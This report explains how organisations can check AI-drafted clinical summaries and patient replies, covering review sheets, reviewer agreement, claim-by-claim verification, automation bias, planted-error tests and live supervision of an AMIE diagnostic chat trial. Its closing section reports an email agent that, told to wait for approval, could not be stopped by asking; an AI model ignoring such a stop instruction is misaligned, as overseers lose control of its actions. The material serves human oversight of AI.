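The water company's two checkers never reviewed the same draft, so its pilot could not show whether they would have agreed. Researchers who study AI summaries of hospital records have measured how well reviewers agree. A doctor who takes over a patient may have to read dozens of notes by different colleagues. A language model can condense them into a page, but an invented diagnosis or a missing drug could harm the patient. One team built a review sheet for such summaries and tested how consistently physicians used it. Another split summaries into single statements and had three clinicians check each one against the patient's record.

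### A review sheet with nine attributes

The review sheet is PDSQI-9, which Croxford and colleagues (2025) present in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*. It adapts an older sheet designed for physician-written notes. Experts commented on the wording over several rounds (a semi-Delphi process), and physicians then tried the sheet on summaries of real patient records.

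| Attribute | What the physician judges | Keep in a short pilot? |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Whether statements refer to the right source notes | Yes, if drafts contain references |
| Accurate | Whether anything is invented or distorted | Yes |
| Thorough | Whether anything important is missing | Yes |
| Useful | Whether the content suits the reader's task | As one overall question |
| Organized | Whether the order makes sense | No |
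| Comprehensible | Whether the language is clear | No |
| Succinct | Whether the summary avoids repetition and padding | No |
| Synthesized | Whether it connects facts instead of listing them | No |
| Stigmatizing | Whether the wording blames or discredits the patient | Yes, if drafts describe people |

Most attributes have a five-point scale with a written description for each score. The descriptions help because "fairly thorough" means different things to different people. For thoroughness, they distinguish facts the reader needs from facts that might be relevant. The question about stigmatizing language is yes-or-no.

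Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations at about ten minutes each, or about 130 hours in total. That is far more time than is available in a pilot for testing a form. There were fewer summaries than evaluations because several physicians had to score the same summary to measure their agreement.

### Measuring agreement between checkers

The main result was an *intraclass correlation* (ICC) of 0.867. The ICC measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the summaries rather than from inconsistent scoring, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

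The ICC of 0.867 is for the panel's average score, which is more reliable than any one member's score. Suppose that half of the variation in one physician's scores is real and half is noise, so that the ICC for that physician is 0.5. Averaging seven physicians reduces the noise to a seventh, and the ICC rises to 1 / (1 + 1/7), or 0.875. If the panel had seven members throughout, an ICC of 0.867 implies about 0.48 for one physician and 0.65 for the average of two. Croxford and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575, which measures agreement between individual raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a pilot with a single checker, reliability will probably be closer to these lower figures.

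The panel's ICC also doesn't reflect constant differences in strictness, so it would stay the same if one physician always scored a point lower than the others. These differences matter in a pilot because a stricter checker would reject drafts that another would send.

When checkers give verdicts instead of scores, researchers often use *Cohen's kappa*. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept marking the same share of drafts as faulty:

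κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two checkers both review 24 drafts for material errors.

| | Second checker finds an error | Second checker finds none |
|---|---|---|
| First checker finds an error | 1 | 2 |
| First checker finds none | 2 | 19 |

They agree on 20 of the 24 drafts, or 83%. But each found an error in only three drafts, so they would agree on 78% by chance. Kappa is (0.833 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or 0.24.

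High agreement with a low kappa is common. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* evaluates software that writes notes from doctors' conversations with patients. Two groups of evaluators scored 55 notes for freedom from hallucination (invented content). Their scores matched exactly in 74.5% of cases, yet kappa was 0. This can happen when one group gives every note the same score, because its scores then don't distinguish worse notes from better ones.

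*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* is closer in size to a pilot. Seven residents scored 31 summaries of phone calls about heart attack patients, with two residents scoring each summary. Of the 248 pairs of scores, 62% matched exactly, but the average kappa was only 0.19. The researchers then read the comments on the five summaries with the largest disagreements, which is worth doing in a pilot because it can reveal an ambiguous question on the sheet.

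Kappa can also understate agreement when errors are rare. Another measure, Gwet's AC1, calculates chance agreement differently and gives 0.79 for the same 24 drafts. With so few cases, the plain counts are more useful than either figure. Both checkers found an error in one draft, and only one checker found an error in each of four others. The team leader should look at those four before deciding anything about the agent.

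### Fitting the sheet to a short pilot

A pilot of 24 drafts does not need all nine attributes. Its main purpose is to find errors that would harm someone, so the review sheet has to keep accuracy and thoroughness. The evaluators of the Arabic-English notes also agreed most on these two attributes after correction for chance, with kappas of 0.28 and 0.35. Kappa was 0.12 for organization and slightly below zero for succinctness and clarity. Those evaluators used a modified version of the older sheet, so the figures may not apply exactly here, but questions about style seem likely to take up checkers' time and produce mostly disagreement.

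An accuracy score is also a poor substitute for a list of errors. If a checker gives a summary 3 out of 5, the number doesn't show which sentence was wrong or whether the mistake would have changed the treatment. The water company's line-by-line sheet records both. The pilot could use that sheet for errors and add one question about whether the draft would help its reader.

An organisation that writes its own sheet can test it with little effort. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* condensed 43 criteria into 12 questions, which five physicians then applied independently to 20 summaries. None of the five had helped to write the questions, a sensible precaution because the people who write a form already know what each question means. In a pilot, two checkers could independently review the same eight drafts and compare their sheets before reviewing the rest alone.

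### Splitting a summary into claims

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system that automates the comparison of a text with a patient's record. It works in four steps, which a person can also follow by hand:

1. A language model splits the text into *atomic claims*, simple sentences that each make one assertion.
2. The system splits the notes in the patient's record in the same way and stores the results, along with the type and time of each note.
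3. For each claim, it searches the stored entries by meaning and by wording, and retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant.
4. A language model compares the claim with those entries, gives it one of three labels and explains why.

A claim is *supported* if the record fully confirms it. It is *not supported* if the record contradicts it or confirms only part of it, and *not addressed* if the record doesn't mention it.

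In one example from Chung and colleagues, an AI-written summary gave worsening septic shock (a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection) as the reason a patient needed a breathing tube and drugs to raise his blood pressure. The record supported the part about the drugs, but the nurses had noted that he received the tube for a procedure. A checker who gave the sentence a single verdict could easily have passed it, since most of it was right. The system labelled 27 of the summary's 30 claims as supported, two as not supported and one as not addressed.

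A draft summary of an invented patient's hospital stay might read: "Mr Hale came in with pneumonia and received antibiotics through a drip. The antibiotic damaged his kidneys, which recovered before he went home. His daughter will manage his tablets."

| Claim | What the record contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He came in with pneumonia | Admission note and chest X-ray, 3 March | Supported |
| He received antibiotics through a drip | Drug chart, 3 to 7 March | Supported |
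| His kidney function got worse | Blood test, 5 March | Supported |
| The antibiotic caused this | Doctor's note, 5 March, which blames dehydration | Not supported |
| His kidneys recovered before he went home | Blood test, 8 March | Supported |
| His daughter will manage his tablets | No entry | Not addressed |

The checker can correct the stated cause of the kidney problem from the doctor's note. But she can't tell from the record whether the agent invented the daughter's help or someone mentioned it on the ward, so she has to ask about it or delete the sentence.

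A model can make mistakes when it splits a summary into claims. One real summary listed several tests and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The model combined these into the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had found no infection around the eyes, which that test cannot show. Models differ in how finely they divide a text. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) cites work in which some produced up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. The share of unsupported claims therefore depends partly on who or what did the splitting, which is another reason to count drafts with a material error, as the water company does.

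### How often clinicians agreed about a claim

Chung and colleagues tested their system on hospital summaries for 100 patients from a public set of anonymous records. Each patient had two summaries, one written by a clinician and one by a language model. The researchers split both into atomic claims and, separately, into sentences, for a total of 13,290 statements. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, an updated release by Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), contains 13,070.

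Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement. They saw the statements one at a time, without the full summary, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. This made it harder for fluent prose to sway them.

| Statements | Average agreement between two clinicians | Same, where at least one chose "not supported" |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written summary, atomic claims | 88.5% | 34.0% |
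| AI-written summary, sentences | 84.7% | 31.4% |
| Clinician-written summary, atomic claims | 73.3% | 33.2% |
| Clinician-written summary, sentences | 66.6% | 32.1% |

The last column is the most important for a pilot. Agreement there is low partly because a single dissenting vote puts a statement in this group. But when two clinicians agree and one differs, one of the three pairs agrees, so figures around 33% mean that all three seldom agreed that the record failed to support a statement. The clinicians were good at confirming sound claims but much less consistent at identifying faulty ones.

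A second person should therefore review every claim that a checker marks as unsupported before it counts towards pausing the pilot. The researchers used the label chosen by a majority of three clinicians. When all three chose different labels, two more reviewed the statement and discussed any remaining disagreement.

Agreement was lower for the summaries clinicians wrote, partly because they knew things that were not in the available notes, such as what a patient had told them at the bedside. The same problem arises when a staff member adds something from a phone call to a draft. A later checker will find no source for it unless the staff member also made a note of the call.

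Claim-by-claim checking is slow. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on nearly 40,000 labels, or about 2.4 minutes each. At that rate, one person would need a little over an hour to check a typical AI-written summary of 164 words and 28 claims. A pilot of 24 such summaries would take about 27 hours to check once in full, so the organisers should time two or three closed cases before setting the batch size. Letters about water bills should take less time to check because they contain fewer claims and have shorter files.

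### Three faults that the labels miss

On 6 March, a doctor stopped Mr Hale's blood thinner after a nosebleed and asked for a blood test before he took it again. The draft doesn't mention this. Even if the checker corrected every claim in the table, Mr Hale might go home and restart the drug too early. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not address omissions.

A true claim can also mislead. Suppose the draft added that a chest scan found no blood clot. This claim would be labeled "supported" because it matches the scan report, but the next line of the report describes a lump that needs a second scan. Someone who read only the draft would think the scan was clear.

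The evaluators in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* used a more demanding check, which could catch some of these cases. They were reviewing AI explanations of why a patient might return to the emergency department. They first confirmed each item's value in the record. If an explanation cited frequent earlier visits, for example, they confirmed that the patient had made several in the previous two months. They then read the original notes to see whether the explanation presented the item fairly, and also searched for invented details. For each important claim, a pilot can add the question of whether someone who had read the whole source entry would describe it this way.

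Errors in the record are harder to catch. If an old note wrongly lists an allergy to penicillin, a draft that repeats the allergy will match its source. Chung and colleagues point out that such errors can persist in older notes after a clinician has corrected them in a newer one, and their system may retrieve the old note and treat it as true. A checker can reduce the risk by looking for later entries on the same subject and marking any conflict on the sheet. If the record contains no correction, only someone with outside knowledge, such as the patient, can identify the mistake.

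### A second pass from the record to the draft

As with the asylum summaries, the checker has to start from the record to find an omission. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a practical way to do this. Clinicians choose a small set of key facts for each patient, and the evaluation then checks whether the summary includes each one. These yes-or-no checks replace a vague judgment of whether the summary is good.

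In a pilot, the second pass could work as follows:

1. Before anyone opens the draft, a person who knows the work reads the record and lists five to ten facts that would change what the reader does next. For each fact, she notes where it appears.
2. The checker looks for each fact in the draft and marks it as present, missing or distorted.
3. The checker opens the most recent entries that the draft did not use, starting with changes to treatment, unfinished tests and instructions for later.
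4. The checker decides whether each missing fact is a material error, using the definition in the protocol.

Mr Hale's list might contain the pneumonia, the temporary kidney problem, the stopped blood thinner, the blood test due before he restarts it, and the second scan. The draft includes only the first two.

The person who writes the list can also overlook something. For the first few cases, two people could write separate lists and compare them. If the lists differ widely, the pilot needs a clearer definition of "key fact" before it can measure omissions.

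Patients in the VeriFact study typically had 25 notes of about 375 words each, or about 9,400 words in total. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, a study at a New York hospital, doctors had ten minutes to review each patient's record. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a doctor could read about a quarter of a 9,400-word record in that time. A checker with so little time should start with the latest medication list and the discharge plans, and the review sheet should show which parts of the record nobody read.

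Deciding which facts matter to the reader is the difficult part of this pass, so it makes sense to use the specialist's time for the list and have someone else, or possibly a language model, search for each fact.

### Using a language model for the first check

There is fairly strong evidence that language models can do some of this checking. For AI-written summaries, Chung and colleagues' best configurations matched the clinicians' final labels for 88.8% of atomic claims and 92.7% of sentences. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* gives 93.2% for the version later published in the journal *NEJM AI*.

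The researchers suggest that the system exceeds the average clinician, because two clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time. But the system was compared with the majority vote of three clinicians, which is a steadier standard than the single colleague each clinician was compared with. If two clinicians agree on 88.5% of atomic claims, one of the three dissents on about 17% of them, so each clinician differs from the majority on about 6%. The average clinician would then match the majority about 94% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the system. For sentences, clinicians would match it about 92% of the time, roughly level with the system. This calculation favours the clinicians, because each one's vote counts towards the majority. Even so, the results show that the system is a useful checker, but not that it is clearly better than a clinician.

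Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a checker catches rare errors. Most claims in the AI-written summaries were supported, so even a checker who approved everything would agree with the clinicians most of the time. Judging whether an automatic check is safe requires measuring the share of faulty claims it flags.

The system's accuracy depended on how many record entries it retrieved for each claim. One of the best configurations agreed with the clinicians on 70.9% of atomic claims with five entries and 88.8% with 50. The order of the entries could also change the answer, as it did for a claim that a patient became confused because he had taken a sleeping pill instead of his methadone. When the system listed seven entries by relevance, the model labelled the claim unsupported because doctors had blamed an infection. When it listed the same seven by date, the model labelled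 the claim supported because a nurse had noted that he took the pill. The nurse's note confirms that he took the wrong pill, but not that the pill caused his confusion.

Language models can also complete review sheets. According to *Artificial Authority*, a review of such uses in healthcare, Croxford and colleagues had several models score summaries with PDSQI-9. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an ICC of 0.818 with the clinicians and took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. At that speed, a model can score far more summaries than people could read. But an ICC measures whether the model's scores rise and fall with the clinicians' across many summaries, so a model with a high ICC could still overlook a dangerous mistake in a single summary.

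To detect omissions, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used a jury of several language models to check whether each key fact appeared in a summary, and concluded that the jury could reliably replicate experts' judgement. This division of work is sensible because clinicians had already chosen the facts and the models only had to look for them. The jury cannot detect the omission of a fact that the clinicians forgot to list.

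#### Errors that both models share

An automatic check is least useful when it repeats the mistake that caused the error. In the VeriFact preprint, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims, though with different instructions for each task. If it misread an abbreviation while writing, it could misread it again while checking. Any such shared errors lower the 88.8% agreement with clinicians, but that figure doesn't show how many faulty claims the model missed for this reason.

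Suppose an agent makes a material error in 5% of drafts and an automatic check catches 80% of those errors. Then 1% of drafts reach the next stage with an error. But if half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the checking model shares, and it catches none of those and 80% of the rest, 3% of drafts reach the next stage with an error.

Using a different model for the check may help, though two models can make the same mistake. The 2026 release of the VeriFact data includes judgements by models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, so researchers can compare which faulty claims each one misses. It also includes versions of DeepSeek-R1, but these are built on Llama, so comparing them with Llama is a weaker test of independence. A separate search of the record also matters, because a checking model that sees only the passages the drafting agent selected cannot detect that the agent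 overlooked a later note.

Asking a model to look for contradictions is a different kind of check. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* uses one prompt to test whether an answer is true and another to find inconsistencies in it. It also compares the automatic check with a manual one. The inconsistency prompt can catch a draft that gives two different doses, but not one that repeats the same wrong dose throughout.

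Some systems also correct the text before anyone sees it. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, a model splits an answer into facts, labels each one true or false, rewrites the false ones and checks again, up to three times. This may well produce better drafts, but in a pilot the loop is part of the agent's configuration, and the remaining errors are those the automatic check missed. Running the same check again would provide little further assurance.

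In a first pilot, people should check every claim before they see the automatic labels. The team can then count the human-confirmed errors the software flagged, the ones it missed and the sound claims it rejected. If people found three material errors and the software flagged all three, its true catch rate could still be as low as 29%, which is too uncertain to let it clear drafts alone. In live use, it could still mark claims for closer attention, provided a person also checks the unmarked ones.

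### Links to source passages

PDSQI-9 rates references to the source notes separately, so an incorrect reference counts against a summary even if the statement beside it is true. This rule is useful in a pilot because a wrong reference wastes the checker's time and may lead her to trust a claim she has not verified.

However, good references do not necessarily make checking faster or more accurate. PDSQI-9 assesses the references, not their effect on checking. Clinicians in the VeriFact study had a searchable PDF of each patient's notes but no links from the claims. They averaged 2.4 minutes per claim, which gives a rough idea of how long checking takes without links. Neither study compared checkers with and without links.

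A link could also lead a checker to read too little. If the statement about Mr Hale's chest scan linked only to the sentence that rules out a blood clot, she could confirm the statement without seeing the lump reported in the next line. The link should open the whole report at the relevant sentence. She should also search for later entries when a claim concerns something that can change, such as a dose or a diagnosis.

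A pilot can measure how links affect checking time with little effort. The team leader could randomly choose 12 of the 24 drafts to have links, give each checker six drafts with links and six without, and compare each checker's minutes per claim on the two sets, since one checker may read faster than the other. The batch is too small to show whether links change the number of missed errors. To test that, the organisers would need many more drafts with planted errors, including claims linked to real passages that do not support them.

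## Draft replies to patients: how often checkers miss errors

When a checker misses an error, the review sheet records the draft as sound. Two organisations could therefore run the same agent on the same cases and report different error rates because one has better checkers. The water company planted four errors in its checkers' queue to see how many they would miss. A study of American doctors included a similar test, with a similarly small set of drafts.

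### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Patients at many American clinics write to their doctors through a secure website called a *patient portal*. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help doctors with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply, and the doctor sends it, edits it or writes a new one.

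Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested how well doctors check such drafts. They recruited 20 practising primary-care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, edited the drafts and "sent" them. It was a simulation, so no patient received a reply. Four of the drafts contained errors:

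- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports in its summary of the study that each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four.

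Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four physicians must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that a checker has found the error.

In a survey after the exercise, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. At least 17 of the 18 physicians who trusted the AI had just sent a reply containing an error. A sponsor who asks checkers whether they trust the agent will therefore learn very little about its accuracy.

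The study had no comparison group of physicians who answered without drafts. Some physicians might have overlooked the blood clot anyway, so the study shows how often they missed errors in the drafts, but not how many of those misses the drafts caused. Neither summary reports whether the physicians knew that some drafts were faulty. If they did, staff who haven't been warned would probably miss even more.

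*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live pilots used few of the AI-drafted replies, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details give physicians extra editing work. Neither finding shows how many errors remained after the edits.

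Human checking can also work well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But garbled words are often visible on the page, and the same paper warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

### Why the stomach-bug reply looked acceptable

*Diabetic ketoacidosis* is a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, and it needs urgent hospital treatment. Like a stomach virus, it often causes vomiting and stomach pain. In the simulation, the child had textbook signs of the condition, but the draft reply gave generic advice about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 physicians noticed the error.

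A draft reply can give accurate general advice about stomach viruses and still be wrong for this child. A physician who reads the draft before the symptoms already has a common illness in mind, and some of the symptoms fit it. Medical Economics lists this as one possible explanation for the missed errors and calls it *functional fixedness*, meaning that people fail to consider other diagnoses once the AI's answer seems plausible.

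A physician could read the patient's message first and note how urgent it is before opening the draft. Checking the draft claim by claim would not have helped much, because the danger was in the message. To catch the vaccination error, the checker has to open the current guidance, because the advice had once been right, like the water company's credit at last year's price.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's answer despite signs that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error: errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, such as outdated vaccination guidance, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not point out, such as a possible blood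 clot.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

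*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in 2025, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six invented cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT's written recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them, according to the trial's registry entry on MedPath.

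Physicians given sound recommendations ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given a set that included faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. Only three of the second group's six recommendations were faulty, so if both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the adjusted gap on the faulty ones was about 37 points.

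Other evidence suggests a smaller problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without it tested experts on their own kind of work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

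Physicians did familiar work in both the patient-message study and the Pakistani trial, so expertise alone is not a safeguard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. An organisation therefore has to measure its checkers' catch rate on its own drafts rather than take it from a published study.

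### What improves detection

The Pakistani trial shows that trained doctors still follow wrong advice. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, including practice in judging AI output. Both groups received it, so the trial cannot show how much the training helped. Professional experience seems to help, as it did with the mammograms. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that a higher level of radiology training had a strong protective effect, though with only 20 residents.

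There is better evidence for warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light-coloured accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

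The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one worked. The traffic light also depends on other models detecting the error. They may more easily detect an error that a researcher inserted than one they would have made themselves.

Telling checkers that drafts contain fewer errors than they do could lead them to miss more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts containing wrong figures. When told that 3% of drafts were wrong, although the true share was 30%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer sources per draft. In a separate test, it caught none of the wrong figures without looking anything up, 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and all with nine. People may behave differently, but a pilot should still give its checkers an error rate measured on similar cases, or not give them one.

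#### Answering before seeing the draft

According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found no clear benefit from this in *From Tool to Teammate*. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians either to see an AI's opinion from the start or to write their own assessment first. The groups' average scores were 85% and 82% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. But the researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored about as well as the clinicians who used it. Following good advice improves a diagnosis score, so this trial is weak evidence of how well people catch bad advice.

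A checker's first answer probably helps most when the checker is confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of trials when their confidence was lowest and in 35.9% when it was highest. The analysis was exploratory and included only 27 people.

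Writing a full reply before opening the draft would remove the time saving that the pilot is meant to test, but a short note may be enough. For example, a water company clerk could first write down which price applies and whether the company owes anything. She should keep the note from the agent, because Everett and colleagues saw signs that their AI's supposedly independent opinion had shifted towards the clinician's answer.

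Other ways to make people think again have had mixed results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had some participants read arguments for both possible answers before they questioned an AI. This improved accuracy when the AI was wrong but did not help overall. In their second study, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts for people checking AI plans and drafts. People missed fewer errors with a prompt about assumptions than with what-if questions, but neither differed significantly from no prompt.

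#### Time, pay and extra work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong.

Time spent was unrelated to accuracy, and participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones.Theminutes recorded on a review sheet can therefore be used to measure how long checking takes, but not how careful it was. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference to accuracy either, although it was only 75 pence. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

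Half of the participants had to supply the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They accepted more wrong figures than the other half, perhaps to avoid the work of correcting them, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). If the main concern in a pilot is missed errors, the checker could mark every mismatch first and correct the draft afterwards.

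The evidence on time limits is inconclusive. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier findings conflict and that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. The water company's limit of six waiting drafts is a reasonable precaution, but no trial has established the right number.

### Correcting the error count

Suppose a batch contains *N* material errors and the checkers catch a share *s* of them. On average they find *F* = *sN* errors, so the estimated number present is:

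N = F / s

If checkers catch a third of errors and find one in a batch, the batch probably contained about three. The estimate is an average. With three errors, these checkers would find exactly one 44% of the time and none 30% of the time.

If checkers find no errors, the formula gives zero whatever the catch rate, *s*, so the upper limit is more useful. When they find none in a batch of 24, the 95% upper limit on the rate of errors they would find is normally about 12%. Dividing that limit by *s* gives the upper limit on the actual error rate. Missed errors can also delay or prevent the pause that should follow the second material error.

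| Share of errors caught | Errors implied by one found | Upper limit after a clean batch of 24 | Chance of a pause if 20% of drafts have an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 12% | 97% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 16% | 89% |
| 50% | 2 | 23% | 71% |
| 33% | 3 | 35% | 48% |

If checkers miss errors as often as the physicians in the simulation did, an agent that makes errors in one draft in five would have about a 50% chance of finishing the batch without a pause.

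The water company's checkers caught three of four planted errors and found one real error. A catch rate of 75% would imply about 1.3 real errors in the batch. But three out of four is compatible with any catch rate from about 19% to 99%, so the batch could have contained anywhere from one to about five real errors. Even this range doesn't account for the role of chance in finding that one error.

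The catch rate also depends on the kind of error. Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they could detect only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Each error found would suggest a total of 1.2 errors at the 82% rate, but 3.2 at the 31% rate. If the organisers plant only typing errors, they will probably overestimate how well checkers detect a misapplied refund rule.

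Omissions may be even harder to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

Before dividing the number of errors found by *s*, someone has to confirm that the errors are real. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study in which AI and people extracted quality measures from hospital records. When they disagreed, the person was wrong nearly half the time. Counting checkers' mistakes like these as agent errors, then dividing by *s*, would make the agent look much worse than it is.

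Having two checkers review the same drafts independently is another way to estimate how often they miss errors, and it requires no planted errors. In the earlier example of 24 drafts, each checker found errors in three drafts, but only one of those drafts was the same. The second checker therefore caught one of the first checker's three, which suggests that she catches about a third of faulty drafts. If so, the three she found imply about nine faulty drafts in total, although the two checkers together found only five. The estimate of nine is very rough, and it will be too low if some errors are hard for both checkers to see.

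### Planting errors safely

A planted error must never reach a customer or distort the results of the batch. The safest way is to put it in an extra draft outside the batch:

1. One person, who checks no drafts herself, writes the planted drafts and keeps the only list of them.
2. She uses closed cases and dummy accounts, as the water company did, and does not add errors to a live customer's draft or to the records that staff use.
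3. She places them at random points in the queue, in the same format as the agent's drafts.
4. As soon as a checker has given a verdict, she withdraws the draft. She counts the error as caught only if the checker identified it, since an edit elsewhere in the draft proves nothing.
5. She leaves planted drafts out of the batch's error count and checking times. If a checker reports a planted error that would otherwise pause the run, she tells the team leader before he halts it.
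6. At the end she accounts for every planted draft and shows the checkers what they missed.

Staff may object that the test is a trick. The organisation can warn them, as the water company did, and promise to use the results to improve the checking procedure rather than to rate individuals. The warning makes the test fairer but probably also makes checkers more vigilant than usual.

Another objection is that planted errors differ from real ones. Litvak acknowledges that he does not know how his compare with those in real papers. Beck and colleagues reduced the problem by copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made in earlier work. The water company could do the same by reusing the outdated price from case 5 with a new name and new figures. But the organisers can only copy mistakes that someone has noticed, so the ones that are hardest to spot will be missing. This and the advance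 warning are both likely to make the measured catch rate too high and the corrected error count too low.

Planted drafts also take up checkers' time. At nine minutes each, four of them add 36 minutes to the water company's batch, which is worthwhile because they reveal that one checker skipped the list of required contents. Planting many more would take longer and could also make the test less realistic. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, so a checker who meets a planted error every hour may stay more alert than one who reviews a good agent's work for days without finding anything.

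If the agent goes into live use with review, the company could plant one error a week. If checkers caught 38 of 50 planted errors over a year, the plausible range for their catch rate would narrow to about 62% to 87%, provided the checkers and their procedure had stayed much the same.

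## Stopping an agent during a live run: a Boston clinic and an email inbox

A checker can set a doubtful draft aside and review it later, but when an agent talks to people or changes records, its supervisor has to notice trouble and halt it while it is running. In a Boston trial of a Google chatbot, a doctor watched every conversation, using written criteria for when to interrupt. In February 2026, a Meta researcher told an agent to wait for her approval before it did anything to her email, then found she could not stop it by asking.

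### A physician on every call

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. The patients had urgent appointments at a primary-care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. They chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and the practice's doctors received a transcript and a summary.

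Patients read AMIE's questions and suggested diagnoses without anyone checking them first, so the trial was not draft-only. Only AMIE's treatment plans stayed hidden from patients and doctors, as in a silent trial.

One hundred patients completed a conversation. A physician watched each one live on a video call while the patient shared their screen. Seven physicians did this work, with their cameras and microphones off. Their training told them to interrupt in any of four situations:

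- They feared immediate harm to the patient or someone else.
- The conversation with the AI was causing the patient significant distress.
- They saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to end the session.

The supervisor was on the same call as the patient, so they could interrupt without relying on AMIE to follow an order. After each chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

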